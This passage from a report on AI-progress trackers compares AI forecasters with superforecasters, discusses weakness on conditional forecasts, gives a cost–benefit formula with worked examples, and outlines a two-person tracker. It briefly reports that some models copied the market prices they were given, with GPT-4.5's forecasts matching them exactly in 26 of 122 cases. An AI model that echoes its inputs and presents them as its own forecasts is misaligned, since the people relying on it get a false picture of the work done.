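In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, said that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The overall difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), which is compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

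The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to compare the two groups. It warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment had raised the same objection in the spring, along with several others. The superforecasters had worked without teams and under time pressure, with about eight people answering each question instead of Good Judgment's usual 16 or more. AI developers now know what kinds of data the benchmark covers and can prepare for them. Some models also copied the market prices they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly.

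Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it also has a financial interest. In April it pointed to the superforecasters' clear lead on market questions, but that lead had disappeared by July. Its objection that ForecastBench doesn't test how well forecasters update is more relevant to a tracker, since updating is most of the work of maintaining one.

A direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus gives better evidence on overall accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters does not reliably improve a forecast.

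A tracker's likelihoods are all conditional forecasts, and AI systems seem to be worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant difference when it tested AI systems in about late 2025. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure.

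Those experts also said that when someone tells an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without really working out what would follow. A tracker using its likelihoods would then count almost any impressive result as evidence for the fast hypothesis, including results that are just as probable under the slow one. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have, so they aren't an easy way to correct for human caution.

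For now, a keeper can most safely use AI systems to find evidence, group reports of the same event and draft log entries. The budget allows 12.5 hours a month for reading and logging. If she only had to check the AI's work, and that took 3 hours, the monthly total would fall from 36.5 hours to 27. Letting an AI system estimate the likelihoods as well, with a person checking a fifth of them, would cut it to about 17 hours. But estimating likelihoods is the task for which the evidence about AI forecasters is weakest, and Murphy's experiments with explicit updating by language models are another reason for caution. People should write the questions too, or at least edit them closely, because in Good Judgment's trials AI systems wrote questions that had ambiguous rules for settling the answer or relied on data that didn't exist.

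### What a month of warning is worth

Before starting a tracker, a team should write down which decision the tracker might change, how long the team would need to act, and what it would do differently with an extra month's notice. If the answer is nothing, the extra month has no value to the team. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A log of evidence can help the team explain both.

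The tracker is worth keeping if

N × L × V > K + A × F

Here N is the number of relevant milestones a year, L is the extra lead time in months, V is the value of a month's warning, and K is the yearly cost of the tracker. A is the number of extra false alarms a year, and F is the cost of each. L should count only months of warning that the team could use and would not have had otherwise, for example by extending a trend line.

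Suppose a company's security team wants to finish an overhaul of its software before AI systems become much better at hacking. Each month of warning saves it $20,000 in emergency contractors, and it expects one such milestone every two years. The tracker costs $24,000 a year, roughly the earlier budget at superforecasters' rates. It also causes one extra false alarm every five years, at a cost of $10,000. The lead time at which the tracker pays for itself is

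(24,000 + 0.2 × 10,000) / (0.5 × 20,000) = 2.6 months

If a month of warning were worth only $2,000, the tracker would need a lead of 26 months, longer than even Sempere hoped for. Nobody has measured a tracker's lead on AI milestones, so the team can't calculate whether the tracker will make a profit, but it can decide whether a lead of 2.6 months is plausible enough to bet $24,000 on.

### A tracker for a small team

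Two people could run a much smaller version, built around one decision. They would need a hypothesis of fast progress, one of slow progress and a "none of these" remainder, with the probabilities of all three set in advance. Five indicators would be enough to start with, including at least one that measures real work. For each indicator, they should record the data source, the date to check it and a possible replacement.

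Each month they would choose up to six separate events and independently estimate the probability of each under the fast and slow hypotheses. Each person would make up to 12 judgements, which would take an hour. One of them would spend another hour collecting and logging the evidence, and both would spend half an hour discussing their differences, for a monthly total of 4 hours. Repairing indicators would take another 4 hours each quarter, bringing the total to 64 hours a year, or about $3,600 at superforecasters' rates. Using the security team's other figures, the tracker would pay for itself if it gave a lead of about 17 days, though a tracker with so little evidence might provide less warning.

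The team should also spend a few minutes each month recording two other kinds of forecast before seeing the calculated probability. Each person writes down an unaided probability for the milestone, and one of them records what a simple trend line implies. After a year or two, they can check which of the three kinds of forecast tended to change first, and whether any of them affected the team's decisions. If the calculated probability never changed before the others, the team could keep the log and stop doing the calculation.
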